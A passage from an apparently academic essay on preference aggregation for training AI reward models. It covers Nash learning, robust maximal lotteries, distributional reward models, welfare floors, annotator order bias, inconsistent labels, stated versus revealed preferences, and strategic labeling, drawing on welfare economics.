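The Borda winner has a high win rate against the average sampled response, but not necessarily against the best one. The proof for Borda therefore has to compare both the Borda winner and the best response with the average response, which introduces the factor D(η) twice. The guarantee for Nash learning also holds regardless of how developers sample the pairs or how close the policy must stay to the base model, as long as the policy is compared with others that stay equally close.

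Even with this guarantee, Nash learning can ignore how strongly people prefer an option in a particular case. In the Pell Grant example with η = 10, Nash learning leaves out the grant information, as RLHF does, because 58.5% of choices favor the alternative. Users get 40% of the achievable utility, well above the guaranteed minimum of 20%.

Maximal lotteries can also change abruptly when the mix of users changes slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies them as a way to compare AI models on leaderboards. In its example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish-speaking users agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin, which creates a cycle. If 51% of the users speak English, the lottery always picks model 1. If 49% do, it picks models 1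 and 3 about half the time each, and model 2 about 1% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the lowest win rate over a range of possible user populations. If the population could be anything from all English speakers to all Spanish speakers, the robust lottery in this example picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. Its win rate never falls below 40%, whereas model 1 alone wins only 20% of comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers. On votes from the leaderboard LMArena, the ordinary lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its choices over four models. The robust lottery did better in the language group where the ordinary one did worst, and modestly worse in the groups where the ordinary one did best. The study applied the lottery to choosing among finished models, not to training a policy.

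### Distributional preference learning

Another approach keeps the scores but adds a measure of how much people disagree about each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call it distributional preference learning. The reward model outputs a whole distribution of utilities for each response instead of one number. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a), and the predicted win probability is

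p(a,b) = Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, called categorical, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values. Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons. The spread is meant to represent hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it should remain however many labels developers collect.

A controversial response is recognizable by win rates that stay near 50% whether its opponents are good or bad. In Example A, a beats both b and c 60% of the time, although b beats c 90% of the time. The normal version can fit these win rates arbitrarily closely if the spread for a is much larger than for b and c. The mean for a is then the highest of the three, which agrees with the original utilities. But the win rates are equally compatible with utilities that put a last, so the means are not reliable estimates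 of expected utility. The model also treats the two responses' utilities as independent, even though the same annotator judges both.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measure hidden context across a whole dataset by explained variance, the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses' mean utilities. The rest comes from the spread of utility within each response. They applied both versions to HH-RLHF, relabeled as described earlier.

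| Training labels | Explained variance, normal version | Explained variance, categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Explained variance fell in both versions when the researchers combined the labels, even though the models never saw which objective a label was based on. Its level differs so much between the versions that a single figure would be a poor measure of how much people disagree. Comparing datasets is more informative.

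The spread can also change which response ranks higher. A risk-averse developer can score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which is low if the response is bad in even a few contexts. One test prompt was a request for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The normal version gave the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal but also a larger spread, so the refusal had the higher 1st percentile.

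| Reward model trained on combined labels | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical version, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical version, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from risk aversion, because both versions did worse than the standard model when scored by their means. Helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. The model trained only on harmlessness labels was even safer by this measure, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance.

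Risk aversion protects people from responses that some of them would strongly object to, which is a different aim from maximizing expected utility. In Example A, it would rank a last. It would also count against the Pell Grant information, which slightly annoys most students, no matter how much it helps the others.

### A floor under each person's welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues also keep disagreement visible, but by estimating each annotator's preferences separately. They used the Community Alignment dataset, which contains over 200,000 comparisons of AI responses by people in five countries, and kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 comparisons. They described each response by 15 features computed from its text and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. They define a person's welfare as the utility they get from the trained model's choices, minus what they would get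 if it chose between the two responses at random.

Both ordinary RLHF and the model with the highest possible average welfare left some annotators with negative welfare. The researchers therefore considered maximizing average welfare while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a chosen floor. A floor of zero means that nobody does worse than under random choice. They proved that maximizing average welfare with a floor is equivalent to maximizing a weighted average that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

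The floor removed the large losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A few annotators accounted for most of this decline. When the researchers removed one of them from the data, that person's floor no longer constrained the model and everyone else was better off. A floor can therefore give a lot of influence to someone with very unusual preferences, much as expected utility gives it to someone with very strong preferences.

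These results depend on inferred welfare. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a person who chooses consistently appears to have strong preferences and a careless annotator appears to have weak ones, so people get more weight in the average partly for labeling carefully. The fitted models predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. A more flexible model of utility gave broadly similar welfare estimates for individuals, with a correlation of 0.79. Estimates of how much one annotator's participation lowers another's welfare were much less stable. Estimates from two random halves of each person's data had a correlation of only 0.39, so it is hard to tell which annotators cause the losses.

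Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a softer rule that lets a person lose some welfare, relative to a reference model, if the average gain is large enough. The developer chooses a number γ between 0 and 1, and nobody's loss may exceed γ/(1 − γ) times the gain in average welfare. With γ = 0.5, a person may lose no more than the average gain. With γ = 0.9, the limit is nine times the average gain, and with γ = 0 nobody may lose anything.

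## Deciding which choices count as evidence of welfare

Every criterion so far takes a set of choices as given. Some of those choices may be poor evidence of what is good for anyone, because the annotator misread a response, skipped it, or had no opinion about it. An economist can exclude such choices or give them less weight. Developers of reward models do both, usually when cleaning their data, and this can change a ranking as much as switching criteria.

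### The welfare-relevant domain

Bernheim and Rangel use the term "welfare-relevant domain" for the choices an economist uses as a guide to welfare. It may exclude some of a person's choices, and the clearest reason to exclude one is that the person misperceived the options. In one of their examples, someone chooses x after hearing a description of the options, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the person may not have been able to read the written part, so the choice of x is the better guide.

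The unambiguous choice relation can rank more pairs of options on a smaller domain, because removing choices can remove exceptions but never add them. Suppose a reader always picks a long answer over a short one on a laptop, but picks the short one on a phone that cuts off the long one after two lines. If the domain includes both kinds of choice, the relation leaves the two answers unranked, but if it excludes the phone choices, the relation ranks the long answer first.

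Calling a choice a mistake because it conflicts with the person's true preference would be circular, since economists infer the preference from choices. Bernheim therefore counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available, and would choose another available option without the misunderstanding. Someone might pick a box of pears over a box of apples because she misremembers the box of pears as containing bananas. That is a mistake only if she would also choose apples over pears. Later regret is not enough to show a mistake, because she may have changed her mind, but her saying "I thought there were bananas in this box" is good evidence of one.

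By this standard, a developer could discard a label on a medical answer if the annotator cannot say what dose the answer recommended. Disagreement with the majority would not be a reason to discard it, and neither would inconsistency alone. Bernheim and Rangel point out that any single choice is consistent with itself, and it is hard to say how large a consistent set must be before the rest count as anomalies. Asking people which of their two conflicting choices to trust doesn't resolve the conflict, because their answer is another choice made in another frame. When the evidence is incomplete, Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a choice as provisionally suspect and checking whether the conclusions change without it.

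The economist also has to distinguish frames from features of the options. Bernheim and Rangel propose asking whether a condition would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its color belongs to the option. By this test, a response's length is part of the option, but the order in which an annotator sees two responses is a frame, because the eventual user receives only one of them.

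### One pair of responses in two orders

Suppose annotators choose response a over response b 80% of the time when a appears first, but only 40% of the time when a appears second. They therefore choose b 60% of the time when b appears first and 20% of the time when b appears second.

A reward model that doesn't know the order learns from the pooled win rate. If a appears first in a share s of the comparisons, that rate is

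0.8s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.4s.

When the two orders are equally common, *a* wins 60% of comparisons and scores 0.41 above *b*. If *a* comes first in 90% of comparisons, it wins 76% and scores 1.15 above *b*. The ranking reverses when *a* comes first in less than a quarter of comparisons. At 10%, for example, *a* wins only 44% and *b* scores higher.

Chambers and Hayashi keep every choice but let the economist weight it by its frame. In their formula, each order of presentation is a separate situation, so it doesn't matter how often each order occurred. They suggest that being chosen from a later position should count at least as much as being chosen from an earlier one, because people are less likely to choose options near the end of a list. With weights v₁ for the first position and v₂ for the second,

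W(a) = 0.8v₁ + 0.4v₂ and W(b) = 0.6v₁ + 0.2v₂.

Response a leads by 0.2(v₁ + v₂), whatever the weights. With only two options, position weights always cancel this way, so a ranks first whenever its two win rates add up to more than 100%.

The weights can matter once there is a third response. Suppose a and b each beat the other half the time in either order. Against c, a wins 90% of the time from the first position and 30% from the second, while b wins 60% from the first and 58% from the second. With equal weights, a ranks slightly above b. If a win from the second position counts double, b ranks first because its wins depend less on the order.

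To decide which choices to exclude, developers need a view about why the order matters. One possibility is that 40% of annotators pick the first response without reading the second, while the others read both and choose a two thirds of the time. This matches the observed rates, since a would win 40% + 60% × 2/3 = 80% of the time when shown first and 60% × 2/3 = 40% when shown second. If developers could identify and remove the labels from people who didn't read both responses, a would win 67% of the rest in either order.

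| Win rate of a over b | a first in 90% of comparisons | a first in 50% | a first in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 76% | 60% | 44% |
| Equal weight for each order | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Careless labels excluded | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The unambiguous choice relation still wouldn't rank the pair, because the careful annotators disagree. Excluding all the comparisons shown in one order would be hard to justify, because the reason for distrusting the labels applies equally to both orders. The result would also depend on which order was kept, with a favored 80 to 20 when a comes first and b favored 60 to 40 when b comes first.

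### Randomizing, filtering and weighting

Randomizing the order of responses gives the two frames equal weight. If an interface always showed the new model's answer first, and 40% of annotators again read only the first answer, the new model's answer would win 70% of the time against an equally good one.

Randomization turns a bias toward one response into noise. If the share of careless labels is the same for every pair, the noise moves all win rates toward 50% by the same proportion and doesn't change the Borda order. The order can change if annotators are careless more often with some responses than with others. Suppose careful annotators choose a over b 60% of the time, a over c 90%, and b over c 80%, so a has the highest Borda count. If a is so long that 60% of the labels in its comparisons are coin tosses, its win rates fall to 54% and 66%. Response b then has the highest Borda count,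 at 1.26 to a's 1.20.

Filtering out those labels corresponds to shrinking the welfare-relevant domain. Weighting annotators is a milder version of this. In the two-order example, with the orders balanced, halving the careless annotators' weight raises a's win rate from 60% to 62.5%, while removing them raises it to 67%. Chambers and Hayashi require every weight to be positive, so their method can reduce a bad label's influence but never eliminate it. Reducing the weight of a person, rather than a particular label, also reduces the influence of that person's values.

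### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotations express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of research showing that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and form some opinions only when asked. They distinguish four kinds of response. Developers should exclude or downweight answers with no preference behind them, and interpret preferences formed on the spot with caution. If the task caused errors, they should improve the task or the screening. The fourth kind, genuine preferences, is suitable for training.

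Some of their evidence comes from PRISM, the dataset with the inconsistent ratings of a greeting. Among 683 pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same person, 136 (20%) had ratings at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. The researchers classified the 44 of these pairs in which the exchanges were identical, and judged that 25 reflected no preference and 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot. Because they selected these pairs for their inconsistency, the proportions do not show how common either kind is among all labels.

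The researchers also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. Annotators who were less inconsistent than average rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

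The reversals show that filtering matters, but not that the filtered judgments are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits barely predict inconsistency, so developers cannot rely on these traits to recruit more consistent people.

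They recommend four checks: repeating items in a later session, rewording them without changing the meaning, randomizing the order, and including several items about the same value. Developers could repeat only a small subset of the items to limit the extra work. The checks would miss an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers also meant "kind". Finding such differences requires interviews or comparisons between groups.

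Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of noise wouldn't make this sorting unnecessary. The inconsistency in their data leans toward lenient judgments, so it wouldn't simply average out, and an absent preference needs different treatment from an unstable one. Bernheim would still object to the sorting. He suspects that people form most of their overall judgments only when they have to choose, and he would defer to those judgments anyway if the person understood the options. On his view, the two ratings of a neutral answer about Kanye could both deserve respect, which would make the answer's value to that person ambiguous.

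### Asking people what they want

If choices are unreliable, developers could ask people to describe their preferences instead. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 267 people. Each person made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the person's next 13 choices correctly 74% of the time from the earlier choices and 71% of the time from the instructions.

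Without any information about the person, the model was right 65% of the time. Adding the person's choices raised accuracy by nine percentage points, and adding their instructions raised it by six. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the instructions. When the AI wrote instructions based on each person's choices, accuracy was 73%, so text can convey the preferences about as well as choices do, but people had trouble writing it. The advantage of choices was largest for people who often departed from expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk. Still, instructions worked better for 28% of participants. When asked which kind of information the AI should use, participants did not pick the more accurate one significantly more often than chance.

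The experiment measures how well the AI predicts people's choices, which is not the same as measuring their welfare. If someone makes the same mistake in both sets of lotteries, the earlier choices will help the AI repeat it, and a written instruction that avoids the mistake will count as less accurate. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences differ, for example because of a bias toward immediate rewards.

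Bernheim prefers choices for a different reason. People choosing for themselves weigh everything that matters to them, and a planner acting for them has to do the same. A question about happiness may leave out some of what matters. In his example, a guest at a party says that wine would make her happier than soda, but chooses soda because she has to drive home. He would use answers about happiness to predict what people would choose if they understood the options, not to measure welfare directly.

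An annotator picks one of two responses, but usually for pay, under someone else's instructions, and without having to rely on the one they pick. An annotation label is in some ways closer to a survey answer than to a choice with consequences, which weakens Bernheim's reason for deferring to it.

### Inferring welfare from a theory of the mistake

Excluding mistakes doesn't help if the same mistake affects every choice. Suppose an app always displays b below the edge of the screen, and a reader who would prefer b never scrolls down. The reader always chooses a, so the unambiguous choice relation ranks a first. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) cites a 2012 result by Masatlioglu and coauthors that the relation can give the wrong preference when attention is limited. The alternative is to model how people overlook options and use the model to work out what they prefer.

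In Patel's model, consumers all have the same preferences but ignore any product above a personal price limit. Suppose a product is worth $10 to everyone, and half the consumers ignore it if it costs more than $6. If the price rises from $5 to $7, that half stops buying and each of them loses $5 of value. An economist who assumed full attention would explain the same sales by differences in taste, with the product worth $6 to half the consumers and $10 to the rest, and would conclude that those who stop buying lose only $1 each. Patel proves that the attention model can reproduce any sales data generated by a widely used class of varied-taste models, and that the losses it implies from a price increase are at least as large as theirs. If the attention model is correct, economists can calculate the losses from sales data alone, because the product's value equals the price at which nobody buys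 it.

It is hard to know whether the model is correct. Rival theories can fit the same choices, and Bernheim points out that even a single theory can support opposite conclusions about welfare. Suppose people choose the option with the highest s among those whose u exceeds some threshold. If u is an option's value and s is how noticeable it is, they choose the most noticeable option that is good enough. If u is how noticeable the option is and s is its value, they choose the best option that is noticeable enough. Bernheim adds that failed predictions rarely eliminate a theory, because its supporters can adjust it or blame something unusual about the setting.

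The order example has the same problem. Careless reading explains the figures, but so does a population in which 40% prefer a, 20% prefer b, and 40% are indifferent and take whichever comes first. Developers should discard the order-dependent labels if they come from careless reading, but if they come from indifference, they correctly record a tie. A third possibility is that the careless readers would mostly choose b if they read both responses, and if more than three quarters of them would, most annotators prefer b. Records of how long each person spent on the second response could help distinguish carelessness from indifference, but they wouldn't show what the careless readers would have chosen.

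Bernheim answers the attention objection by arguing that good evidence for a theory of inattention is also evidence for excluding the inattentive choices. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant had argued that his and Rangel's approach gives the wrong answer in their model of choices from lists, and he responds that they skipped this exclusion step. Eye-tracking or questions about items lower on the list could show that people hadn't considered them, even if the economist has no complete theory of how people choose. This works if some attentive choices remain, but if none do, as in the app, the economist has to run an experiment or rely on a theory.

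### Labels meant to influence the model

An annotator can also understand both responses perfectly and still choose the worse one on purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counting gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. The color example of Maura-Rivero and colleagues can illustrate this. Three people rank blue first, red second and green last. Suppose the other two truly rank red first, blue second and green last. If everyone reports honestly, blue wins the Borda count, but if those two say they prefer green to blue, red wins.

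| Borda points | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Two people choose green over blue | 6 | 7 | 2 |

If everyone is honest, blue wins. The two supporters of red can change this by choosing green whenever they compare it with blue, although they prefer blue to green. This takes two points from blue, and red wins with its score unchanged. If only one of them did it, blue and red would tie.

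The resulting labels are identical to those in the original example, where the two people honestly ranked blue last, so the two cases can't be distinguished by analyzing the labels. Repeating the questions wouldn't help, because a strategic annotator can give the same answer every time. Misreporting works only for people who can guess how others will vote, and a single annotator among thousands has little influence, though an organized group could have more.

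Such labels are weak evidence of welfare because the annotators are really choosing between a model that favors red and one that favors blue, not between green and blue. Their labels accurately reflect their preference between the models. All five people prefer blue to green, so the unambiguous choice relation would rank blue above green if they labeled honestly, but the strategic labels remove that ranking. Ellis and Huang's participants had little reason to mislead the AI because it acted for one person at a time and its choices could determine that person's bonus. Pooling labels into a shared reward model removes this safeguard against strategic labeling.
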